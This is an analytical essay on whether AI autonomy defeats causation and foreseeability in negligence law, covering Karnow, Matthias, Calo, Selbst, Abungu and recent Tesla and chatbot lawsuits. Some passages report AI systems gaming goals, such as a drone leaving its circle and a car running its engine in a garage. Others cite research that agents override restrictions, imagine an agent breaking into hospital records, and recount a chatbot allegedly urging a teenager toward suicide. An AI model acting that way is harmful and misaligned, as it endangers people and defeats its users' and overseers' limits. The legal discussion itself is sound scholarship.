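# Does AI Autonomy Defeat Causation and Foreseeability in Negligence Law?

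## Negligence law and Karnow's argument that AI defeats it

Negligence is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. It is part of tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever is responsible and recover money, and it is the usual ground for claims after accidents on the road, in hospitals or at work. The injured person, called the plaintiff, must prove, among other things, that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm and that harm of that type was foreseeable.

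AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction, seem to make causation and foreseeability harder to prove. An agent may work in a way that nobody who built or bought it had in mind, and if someone gets hurt, each of those people can say that they did not see it coming. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Curtis Karnow, a San Francisco technology lawyer and former federal prosecutor, argued that tort law would be unable to decide such cases at all. Thirty years later, legal scholars are still arguing about the difficulty he described.

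### Negligence in one accident

Suppose a driver reads a text message while approaching a crossing and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. To succeed in negligence, the cyclist must establish five things. The first is that the driver owed her a duty of care, which is easy to show because drivers owe one to the people on the road around them. The second is breach, meaning that the driver failed to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The third is that the breach was a cause in fact of her injury, meaning that the injury would not have happened without it (lawyers call this the "but for" test). If she swerved out so late that even an attentive driver would have hit her, reading the message was not a cause in fact. The fourth is that the breach was also a proximate cause of the injury. The fifth is damage, so she would have no claim if the car had missed her, however bad the driving.

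The law needs proximate cause because the "but for" test includes far too many causes. Without the friend who sent the message, or the factory that made the phone, the accident would not have happened. Proximate cause limits which of these causes in fact carry liability, and courts usually draw the limit by foreseeability. Karnow illustrates how people choose among causes with a factory that tests matches in a fireproof room full of inert gas. Workers there have struck billions of matches safely. One day oxygen leaks in, somebody strikes a match, and the building explodes. The match and the leak are both causes in fact. People would blame the match after an ordinary fire, but here they blame the leak.

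Foreseeability matters at three of the five points. At duty, a court considers whether someone in the defendant's position should have foreseen injury to a person like the plaintiff. The texting driver obviously should have. *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2020) recounts a harder case from Canada. Two teenagers stole an unlocked car from a commercial garage and crashed it, and one of them suffered a catastrophic brain injury. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2018 that the garage owed him no duty, because there was too little evidence of a foreseeable risk that minors would steal a car and might then drive it recklessly.

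To decide breach, the court considers whether a reasonable person would have foreseen enough danger to act differently. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning, for example, has probably not been careless. To decide proximate cause, the court compares the harm that occurred with the harm that made the conduct careless. A broken leg is the kind of harm that makes it careless to look at a phone while driving.

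The standard is objective. Judges and juries decide what a reasonable person should have expected, regardless of what the defendant actually expected. The standard also changes over time. Karnow points out that bars were once not liable for drunk customers they watched drive away, but now they may be.

A superseding cause is a later event so unforeseeable that it relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. If a builder lays a weak foundation and an earthquake shakes loose a brick that kills a pedestrian, the builder's liability depends on whether the court thinks a builder in that area should have anticipated earthquakes. Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness, though the plaintiff must still show causation. The common law applies it to activities such as using explosives or keeping wild animals. Products liability is the liability of makers and sellers for harm that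 defective products cause.

### Alef

Karnow was not troubled by the expert systems of his day, or even by trained neural networks, because people built them for one task and fed them carefully prepared data. Anyone who used a car-engine diagnostic system to interpret a patient's symptoms would be an obvious defendant. He thought harm from a neural network, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, was easy enough to trace to the program, its trainers or its users. He worried about a program that could choose its own approach and that worked among other programs its author had never seen.

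He took the first half of that from Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whose programs solved problems by finding analogies. Such a program has to be free to follow odd leads, since some turn out to be insights, but it occasionally settles on a bad one. Karnow calls the bad ones "pathological" decisions and regards them as inherent in a creative program. Debugging will not remove them, and testing will not find them all, even in much simpler software. A program with only twenty commands, callable in any order, has 20^10 (about ten trillion) possible sequences of ten commands. At one second per test, running them all would take more than 300,000 years.

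The second half came from networking. In 1996, "agent" meant a program written on one computer that runs on another, where it works with whatever other programs are there. These programs may alter themselves or each other as they run.

Karnow illustrates both with Alef, an imagined system that guides aircraft in and out of a stretch of airspace. Alef consists of agents on board hundreds or thousands of aircraft, in control towers, on airport vehicles and in satellites, with no central program. Aircraft and radar manufacturers wrote some of the agents, pilots wrote others for their own planes, tower staff and weather stations contributed more, and Alef's own agents write new ones when expedient. Agents join and leave all the time. Alef may send a jet by one route on Monday and another on Tuesday, even when the problem looks the same to a human, and forcing it to pick one route would defeat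 its purpose.

Karnow then describes several ways Alef could go wrong. In one, Alef has learned that collision warnings sound long before any collision is near, so it discounts them and routes traffic too close to obstructions. In another, it detects an aircraft losing height fast and infers a fuel problem, when the pilot was dodging another plane. In a third, two agents compete for memory and Alef briefly loses contact with an aircraft at a critical moment.

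Engineers could fix each of these problems with a rule, such as never going below a set clearance or never dropping contact. But they would have to know about the problem first, and they may learn of it only from the accident. They could also impose many rules in advance, but Karnow thinks this would sacrifice too much, because every such rule replaces the system's judgment with a guess somebody made beforehand without the facts. With enough of these rules, there would no longer be any reason to have Alef. Karnow concedes that constraints are a matter of degree, though he does not say how many a system like this could have and still be useful.

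### Two claims about causation

Karnow draws two conclusions from Alef. He runs them close together, but they are different claims and could fail for different reasons.

One of Karnow's arguments is that nobody can foresee Alef's specific misjudgment. He grants that everyone expects software to fail somehow, but says people are liable only when they should have foreseen the type of harm that results. Courts should therefore, he argues, treat the misjudgment as a superseding cause, like an unexpected fog or storm for which no one is liable. He adds that it makes sense as policy to hold people liable for injuries they could have prevented, and that no one could have prevented this one except by banning the technology.

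Karnow supports this with two comparisons. A California court held that McDonald's was not liable when a killer attacked customers in one of its restaurants, because nobody could have foreseen the massacre. Karnow argues that a program's unforeseeable act should likewise relieve the humans behind it of liability. He also cites a disk controller that worked well with most operating systems but occasionally corrupted data under a new one from IBM. He says no reasonable person would have predicted the clash, so there is no basis for holding either manufacturer liable. This second comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the flaw was already known. According to a news report quoted in his own footnote, it had come to light in 1994 and been corrected by a software patch, which the new operating system switched off.

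This first claim depends on how narrowly a court describes the harm. Karnow describes it as one misjudgment by one temporary combination of programs, whereas "a mid-air collision" would be a much broader description. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a recent article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, warns that AI developers may still raise the defence Karnow had in mind, arguing that the particular path to the injury was too novel, complex or obscure for anyone to foresee.

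Karnow also argues that a court could not single out a responsible cause of the Alef crash, which could be true even if somebody had predicted it. When a car's fuel tank explodes, a court can examine the causes (the driver was speeding, a supplier used thin metal, the manufacturer approved the design) and decide that the manufacturer should have acted differently. Karnow argues that Alef's causes are not stable enough to examine this way. An agent that is central at one moment is in the background at the next and may have vanished before any investigator arrives. He writes that the error is "caused by all and none of the transitory participating elements." Courts use proximate cause to select among causes, and he thinks it is useless when nobody can separate them.

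Karnow says that blaming Alef itself would solve nothing, because a program cannot defend a lawsuit or pay damages. He had sketched a scheme of legal personhood for software in 1994, but he did not think it would untangle the causes.

Karnow's second claim does not deny cause in fact. A court may well know that AI agents were among the causes of a crash, and his own remedy depends on someone being able to establish this. He also knows the cases in which judges, faced with several possible culprits, made each defendant disprove its part, but he reads them as shifting the burden of proof without removing the causation requirement. The question is therefore whether a court that can hold several contributors liable together needs the sorting of causes that he thinks impossible.

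### The Turing Registry

Having given up on the courts, Karnow proposes a system of certification and insurance called the Turing Registry, a name that refers to Alan Turing and to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Developers submit agents to the Registry, whose examiners estimate how dangerous each one is. They consider what the agent can decide on its own, how well it responds to remote instructions, how quickly it shuts itself down on someone else's network, and whether it could ever interact with a power grid or a nuclear plant. The more capable and independent the agent, the higher the premium. Once the developer, or anyone else who wants to use or sell the agent, has paid, the Registry inserts an encrypted certificate into it. Airlines, hotels and other sites admit only certified agents, which gives developers a strong reason to sign up.

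The Registry pays the victim if a certified agent was a cause in fact of the harm. Nobody has to prove fault. Because the same fund covers every certified agent, nobody has to identify the responsible one either, and proximate cause no longer needs to be decided. Ordinary liability insurance would not achieve this, since the insurer pays only after someone has established a tort against the policyholder. Policies that cover a person's own losses have exclusions, and disputes over those exclusions raise the question of proximate cause again.

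No one can predict when or how a given agent will fail, but Karnow believes that failures across many agents and many months follow probabilities that an insurer can price. His whole scheme depends on this distinction. He leaves open whether anyone could do the pricing, which he treats as a technical question outside his article. Anyone who accepts that single failures are unpredictable but the overall risk is predictable has to explain why the law should give more weight to the former.

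Karnow acknowledges some other gaps. If Alef diverts electricity and blacks out a neighbourhood, the system may not cover the residents at all. Lawsuits over the scope of coverage would continue, though as ordinary contract disputes. It is also hard to keep a certificate attached to a program that continually rewrites itself, so he would have the Registry certify the messages that agents send and require every message to carry the tag.

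Karnow mostly kept his 1996 view in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), which became a chapter of the book *Robot Law* in 2016. He judged negligence and strict liability "likely insufficient" to reach the companies that sell or use autonomous robots. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi summarise his argument in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), foreseeability is central to all these doctrines, and a complicated robot in a complicated environment produces actions and harms that nobody can foresee in the legal sense. But he narrowed his claim by excluding the drones of the time, which he did not consider truly autonomous. He also closed by speculating about how tort law might come to cover robots and how its tests would change in the process, whereas in 1996 he had written that new legal tests could not solve the problem.

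### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias makes a philosophical version of the argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do, and the operator takes control by using it as specified. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is to blame. This division of responsibility fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting and a good deal of money is lost. He also imagines a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Neither the maker nor the owner could have predicted the behaviour. Such machines learn by trial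 and error, so they cannot work without making errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give them up, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

The gap he describes is a little smaller than its name suggests, because he allows in a footnote that the elevator's maker might still be responsible for selling such a machine without advertising its dangers.

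Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), replies that there is too much responsibility here, not a gap. He understands responsibility as answerability, the obligation to explain oneself to the people one has harmed. On his account, a person is answerable if they caused the harm and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver would be wrong to shrug and call it bad luck, because he owes the parents an account, even if he can say little more than that he did his best and failed. When an AI system takes the driver's place, many people may be in his position: the engineers, the testers, the compliance officers, the people who designed the alerts, and the users.

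This is a plausible account of what people owe one another after an accident, but it partly answers a different question from Matthias's. It identifies who should come forward and explain the child's injury, but not who is to *blame* for it. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not count this as genuine moral responsibility, and he offers his argument as the best explanation of the lorry case, not as a decisive one. His account also leaves open who pays, because a person who is answerable in his sense can still avoid liability by showing due care.

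Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but they should be kept separate. A court in a negligence case measures outward conduct against an objective standard. As Huberman (2021) explains in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, tort law does not judge a defendant's inner character or blameworthiness. A clumsy person who tries hard and still falls short of reasonable care is liable, though few would think badly of him. Under vicarious liability, which is liability for a wrong done by someone else, an employer pays for an employee's careless driving without having done anything wrong itself. Strict liability does not require carelessness at all. Conversely, a driver who reads a text message and happens to hit nobody deserves blame but owes no damages.

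So a gap in blame does not prove a gap in the law. There might still be a legal gap for legal reasons. Huberman sees two obstacles for the victim of an autonomous machine. Putting the machine into service may involve no foreseeable and unreasonable risk, in which case no one has committed a breach. If someone has, it may be hard to show that the breach caused the damage, rather than something the machine learned from its surroundings. Huberman thinks that if the victim cannot overcome these obstacles, negligence law leaves them to bear the loss alone, like the victim of a natural disaster.

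## Whether harm from unpredictable AI is legally foreseeable

Karnow's superseding-cause argument works only if courts describe the harm narrowly, but they usually describe it more broadly. A careless defendant is liable if a reasonable person would have foreseen the type of harm, even if nobody could have foreseen how it came about. Liability therefore depends a good deal on what counts as a type of harm.

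### A lamp and a cauldron

The usual illustration is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that went to the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, with a canvas tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took one of the lamps and went exploring. The younger boy stumbled against the lamp and knocked it into the hole, where the paraffin vaporised and exploded. Flames shot up about thirty feet, and the boy fell in and was badly burned.

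The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the lamp to explode, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim. The House of Lords allowed it because anyone could have foreseen that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might burn himself, as this boy did. Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" and thought its unpredictable behaviour gave the Post Office no defence. He accepted, however, that a defendant might escape liability if a new and unexpected factor intervened, such as a ceiling falling in.

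Nine months later the Court of Appeal found such a factor in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Somebody at Turner's factory had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Nobody thought this dangerous, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted over bystanders, including Doughty. Factories had used these covers for more than twenty years, and only experiments after the accident revealed that the material released water at such heat, which turned to steam and threw the liquid out. Doughty argued that a splash of hot liquid was an obvious danger and that his burns were the same kind of harm. The judges rejected his claim because they did not accept that the eruption was just a large splash.

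Both plaintiffs suffered burns, so Doughty should also have won if "burns" is the right description, and the boy should have lost if the description has to include the explosion. The best way to reconcile the cases is that everyone knew a lamp could burn a child, but nobody suspected that the cover was dangerous. Lord Justice Diplock gave another reason for keeping the description narrow. If the firm had to pay whenever something in the bath turned out to be explosive, however carefully it had checked, it would be under strict liability rather than liable for negligence.

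American courts have the same latitude. Cecil Abungu, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, surveys their decisions in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* and cites a Connecticut test that requires an injury "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". He also says that a plaintiff may lose because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. In the case he cites for this, however, the court found a passenger's injury foreseeable even though a collision had derailed a railway engine and sent it round a circular track into a second crash.

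### Calo's hybrid car

Ryan Calo, a law professor who teaches torts, expects courts to handle ordinary driverless-car crashes well. In *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), a column for Communications of the ACM, he worries about kinds of harm that nobody anticipated. He imagines a hybrid car designed to save fuel and given some freedom to experiment. About a month after entering service, one car learns that it runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery. It therefore runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill everyone in the house.

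The designers tell the court that they expected crashes, and perhaps a car that ran out of fuel and stranded somebody, but not carbon monoxide poisoning. Calo thinks this defense could succeed even under strict liability, because courts still require the category of harm to be foreseeable. He cites a 1954 Washington case in which vibrations from a firm's blasting frightened mink on a nearby farm into eating their young. The firm was not liable, although it would have been if the vibrations had brought down a nearby building.

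Calo gives only the designers' description of the harm. The family's lawyers would say that the victims died because a petrol engine ran in a closed garage, a danger drivers have known about for generations. On that description, the engine is like the lamp in Hughes, a familiar danger that behaved in an unfamiliar way. The manufacturer would compare the case to Doughty instead, arguing that a car that taught itself to charge its battery at night was a new and unexpected factor.

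The family seems to have the better argument. The designers let software start the engine, so they had good reason to consider where the car might be parked when it did, whereas Turner's managers had no comparable reason to suspect the cover was dangerous. Calo's example would be stronger if the car had hurt people in a way nobody had ever associated with cars, just as nobody had associated blasting with mink killing their young.

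Calo makes a more general argument in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), where he calls such behaviour "emergent", meaning useful in ways that nobody predicted. He avoids the word "autonomy" because it suggests that the machine intends something. Engineers want emergence because it saves them from programming every action and sometimes produces solutions that no person would have thought of. But Calo doubts that a court can sensibly ask what a firm should have expected from a machine it sold because it would do unexpected things. He fears that some victims will have nobody to hold responsible, and he thinks courts may eventually have to give up foreseeability as a limit on liability.

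That may be premature, because he ends the 2018 column by suggesting that engineers test adaptive machines in simulated environments, let outside researchers try to provoke them, and perhaps have a machine check with a human before it tries something new. A designer could do all of this without thinking of overnight charging. If a reasonable designer would have taken these precautions, omitting them is a breach, and the court can then consider whether deaths from the car's exhaust are among the harms the precautions are meant to prevent.

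### Tools that know more than their users

Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that foreseeability in the usual sense will rarely be the difficulty. He considers people who use AI to help them make decisions, such as doctors, financial advisers and network-security staff, and divides their tools by purpose. Some tools copy human abilities, and their mistakes are easy to see. Anyone watching can tell whether a driverless car's vision system has recognised a bus, for example. Other tools are meant to find patterns that people cannot see, so a user may have no way of recognising a mistake. For instance, a security tool learns what normal traffic on a network looks like. If an intruder is already inside while it learns, the tool treats the intrusion as normal, and the technician has nothing independent to compare it with.

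At different points in a negligence case, a court may require a foreseeable plaintiff, a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable category of harm. Selbst thinks all three remain foreseeable when people use decision tools. The plaintiffs are the same because a doctor's mistakes hurt patients and their families whether or not software was involved. The category of harm also stays the same. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves was so odd that an expert took it for a mistake, but it was still a move in Go. Similarly, a diagnostic tool that fails produces misdiagnosis, as one would expect. Selbst therefore considers Calo's garage scenario unrealistic, at least for now.

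To illustrate the risk, Selbst uses the story of a drone being trained to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, its trainers switched it off and put it back in the middle, so it learned that the quickest way to the centre was to leave the circle. Selbst grants that behaviour like this could injure someone, but only if the system acts by itself. A person flying the drone would see that an instruction to leave the circle was absurd, and would either ignore it or be to blame for following it.

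This is persuasive for the tools he has in mind, and the reasoning is much the same as in Hughes. But Selbst does not think it helps the patient. Suppose a tool diagnoses a rare disease that the doctor had not considered. It may have detected something she missed, or it may be wrong. If she could reliably tell which, she would hardly need the tool. The outcome will not always show whether the tool was right, because if a patient does badly on a treatment chosen specially for him, nobody can find out how he would have done on a different one. When the truth does emerge, as it usually does with a diagnosis, it tends to emerge through the patient's injury.

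A court cannot find a doctor careless for missing an AI tool's error that no doctor could have detected. Selbst argues that if using the tool was reasonable, the doctor must be liable either for every such error, which is strict liability, or for none. He expects courts to choose no liability, so he treats these errors as a new kind of unforeseeable harm, though he admits that they fit none of the existing kinds.

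It would be simpler to say that the doctor has committed no breach, and Selbst places most of the difficulty in the question of breach. Selbst's dilemma concerns only the person at the bedside, who has to take the tool's reliability on trust. A hospital that bought the tool without looking at its error rate, or a developer that never tested it on similar patients, could have acted differently, and a court can say so without requiring anyone to have spotted the individual mistake.

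Seeing how a tool works can help doctors catch its mistakes. Selbst considers a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues built from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They had designed it so that people could inspect what it had learned, and they found that it rated patients with asthma as *less* likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because people with asthma watch their breathing closely and come in early, and hospitals treat them as emergencies. But using that pattern to decide who needs treatment would be dangerous. A doctor who could see it would know enough to overrule the model, and she might be liable for malpractice if she did not. If she could see only a low risk score, she would have no reason to question it.

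The doctor can overrule the model because she already knows how asthma affects breathing. If the model had instead linked pneumonia to skin cancer, Selbst argues, she could see the link but would not know whether it was an error or a discovery. Making a model interpretable therefore exposes only the errors that conflict with what doctors already know. Experience may help them catch some of the others. Selbst cites a study of a sepsis-detection tool at Duke's hospitals, where staff gradually developed an intuition for how it worked, and what staff learn in this way can become part of what reasonable care requires. He still expects some errors to remain undetectable, and points out that negligence law has always treated some accidents as nobody's fault.

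### Agents without a single purpose

Selbst's reassurance about categories and risks depends on the tool having one job and on a person deciding whether to act on its output. He acknowledged in 2020 that the category of harm might become a problem if AI grew more multifunctional and autonomous, but he thought general intelligence was many years away at best. AI agents in 2026 already meet neither condition. The same agent may book flights, rewrite a database and operate home appliances without needing anyone to approve each step.

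In his column for Communications of the ACM, Calo mentions much simpler systems that had already surprised their makers. A Twitter bot threatened a fashion show in Amsterdam with violence, and the organisers called the police. In the "flash crash" of 2010, high-speed trading algorithms sent the Dow Jones down 10 per cent within minutes. More recent warnings concern agents. Abungu collects research suggesting that agents may take unintended shortcuts to a goal, that they may override or misinterpret their restrictions, and that individually safe steps can combine into something harmful.

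Courts consider what a defendant knew or should have known at the time, so published warnings count against a developer that now gives an agent internet access. The developer can hardly claim to be surprised if the agent gets past a restriction and interferes with somebody else's system. In Doughty, Turner's managers could say that nobody knew the cover could cause an eruption, but other factories could no longer say so after the experiments revealed the danger.

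It is less clear which harms the warnings make foreseeable. A warning that an agent may override a restriction describes how it might misbehave, but not what injury would follow. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's records and changes a dose, and a patient dies. The developer would argue that nobody had warned that an agent could cause a death in this way. The patient's family would answer that if unauthorised changes to computer systems are foreseeable, so is harm to patients when the system belongs to a hospital. The family's argument seems right, at least if the developer knew that its agent could reach such systems, because altering a prescription is dangerous whether or not AI is involved.

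The family could also describe the harm too broadly. Selbst mentions the paradox that if people know an AI system might do anything, almost any harm looks foreseeable. If a court accepted "the agent might do something harmful" as a type of harm, it would exclude nothing and would impose the kind of liability that Lord Justice Diplock refused to impose on Turner. A workable description has to fall somewhere in between, and the obvious basis for one is what the developer allowed the agent to control. Abungu imagines a household agent that switches on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. Even if nobody can explain why the agent did so, fire is a foreseeable result of letting software control a stove.

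### Abungu's proposal

Abungu thinks the law should go further, because developers who plead unpredictability created it themselves. He borrows the idea of an "abstraction choice" from a later article by Selbst and two co-authors. Engineers define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave out everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies water and beans as inputs and does not consider where the beans come from. Abungu argues that AI developers have left out intelligibility in much the same way. They could use decision trees or explicit rules, which people can follow, but they prefer enormous neural networks because these perform better. They also choose to give a system a goal and let it work out its own methods, which makes it autonomous.

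Abungu would therefore ease the foreseeability requirement only at the duty stage, and only where an autonomous agent has caused personal injury and the defendant developed the agent. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, wants courts to read foreseeability broadly when they decide proximate cause. But Abungu thinks plaintiffs are most at risk of losing at the duty stage, because the judge decides duty and can end the case before a jury hears it.

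American states differ on when a duty of care exists. Oregon's courts in effect presume one, and Abungu would keep that approach. Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it, which he would allow only in extraordinary cases, such as a serious threat to national security. In New York and similar states, where judges look closely at the particular facts, he would have courts recognise a general duty covering any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of the developer's AI agent.

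Abungu applies this rule to the example of a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Under the New York approach, the developer could argue that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between its planning software and the hospital's data, and it might win before trial. Under Abungu's rule, the family would only have to show that a malfunctioning or misaligned agent had caused a personal injury. The developer could still argue that it had designed and tested the agent carefully (breach) and that this particular harm was unforeseeable (proximate cause). Abungu wants to leave those arguments to the jury so that liability is not automatic.

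Developers can't choose a transparent design for a capable general-purpose agent, because nobody knows how to build one out of decision trees. Abungu comes close to conceding this when he writes that abstraction choices are "the reason the technology functions as it does". If so, he is faulting developers for choosing to build agents at all. That might be a good reason to make them liable for the harm their agents do, but it would apply just as much to a developer that had taken every possible care, so it is an argument for strict liability.

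Abungu responds that developers could still reduce opacity and unpredictability considerably if they thought harder about what they were leaving out, and that ignoring a known risk is a choice. This argument is stronger for autonomy than for opacity. A developer may be unable to make a neural network intelligible, but it decides whether an agent can use the live internet or act without approval. Courts examine such decisions when they consider breach, so they could hold them against a developer without any new theory of duty.

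His reform would still make a difference in states where judges dismiss cases early, because the heart patient's family would get to a jury. The developer could then argue to the jury, rather than the judge, that nobody could have foreseen this interaction between its software and the hospital's data. The jurors would have to decide whether to describe the harm as that interaction or as a delayed operation.

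## Proving causation and fault when AI is involved

Karnow also argued that a court could not single out the responsible cause of the Alef crash, but courts can sometimes compensate a victim without doing so. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, both had to pay. But both hunters had been careless, and both were in court. A crash victim could not use this rule against forty firms whose software was running nearby, because most of them may have done nothing wrong.

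More often, it is clear that two people's carelessness is a cause in fact of the same accident, and the jury assigns each of them a percentage of the responsibility. In some American states, the victim can collect the full damages from either of them. In Florida, each normally pays only their own percentage.

### A distracted driver and Autopilot

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of an automated system. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo in April 2019 using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed, though the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

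Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in products liability, where they did not have to prove carelessness but still had to prove causation. They argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. They also complained about Tesla's warnings. The jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It valued the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share $42.6 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $19.5 million of that share was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

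Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) sides with Tesla in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, arguing that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Electrek reports in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That cut would leave punitive damages of about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

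The Chamber's point about other cars bears mainly on whether the Tesla was defective. Causation depends on what would have happened if McGee's car had included the missing features. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, for example, he might not have looked away. His recklessness would have been a superseding cause only if Tesla had no reason to expect it, but a maker of driver-assistance systems has good reason to expect drivers to stop paying attention.

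The verdict is good evidence that a jury can divide responsibility between a person and an automated system. It is weaker evidence against Karnow, because the plaintiffs complained about features that Tesla had left out and did not need to explain a strange decision by the software.

Daria Kim, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich, argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (2023) that words like "autonomous" and "unpredictable" make human control seem to disappear. When a self-driving car leaves the road, it has computed an output from its current input and its parameters. People chose the model, selected the data and configured the training method that produced those parameters. Humans still have control, but many people share it, and the difficulty is working out whose act or omission mattered.

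Kim points out that courts had to deal with uncertain causes long before AI. Under one approach, a defendant pays in full if it probably caused the loss and nothing otherwise. Under another, each defendant pays in proportion to the likelihood that it caused the loss. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a supplier's mislabelled images led to a crash, the supplier pays nothing under the first approach and 40 per cent of the damages under the second.

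She also stresses that current systems produce the same output again under the same relevant conditions. This doesn't make their output predictable in advance, but it can help after an accident. An investigator who has the model and the original input can change one thing, run the system again and see whether the harmful output disappears, which is a literal "but for" test. This requires records, so Kim wants firms to document training and operation and to give access to the documents. Records would also help with Alef, whose agents might vanish before an investigator arrived. They would help less with a present-day agent on the live internet, because the websites and other agents it dealt with may have changed by the time anyone tries to repeat the run.

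### Chatbots and suicide

Causation is harder to prove when the victim's own deliberate act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months, grew withdrawn and believed that one of the characters was real. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. He found it five days later and told the character that he could "come home" to her right now. The reply urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

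Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. To establish a duty, she relied instead on the company's control over its chatbots, but the judge noted that she cited no authority for this. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk that they are in a position to control. The judge found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged this duty by claiming that the defendants knew the risks, partly because Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into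 a chatbot's words.

The defendants also argued that Garcia could not use products liability because the app was not a product. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. The judge therefore separated what the chatbots said from how the company had designed the app. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the failure to check ages or the chatbots' human mannerisms. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects."

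A jury might have doubted that. The app was then rated for ages twelve and over, so an age check alone would have let a fourteen-year-old in. Garcia would have needed to show that some other change, such as less lifelike characters or a proper warning to parents, would have saved her son. She alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The May 2025 ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of untested allegations,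 and it does not decide whether the suicide was a superseding cause.

That question is also central to *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* A California couple filed the case in San Francisco after their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, killed himself in April 2025. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, that it discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened. They are suing for negligence and strict products liability.

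OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames his misuse of the system, as Booth reports in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (2025). It also says that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). These messages help OpenAI argue that it took care, but they also make it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, since OpenAI had evidently built the software to respond to it.

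His earlier suicidal thoughts would not settle the matter either. California courts look for a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm, a test that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) applies to chatbot suits. A substantial factor need not be the only one. But if Adam would have died anyway, ChatGPT was not a cause in fact. Kim's method of rerunning the system cannot show whether he would have, because regenerating a chatbot's replies does not reveal what a person would have done without them.

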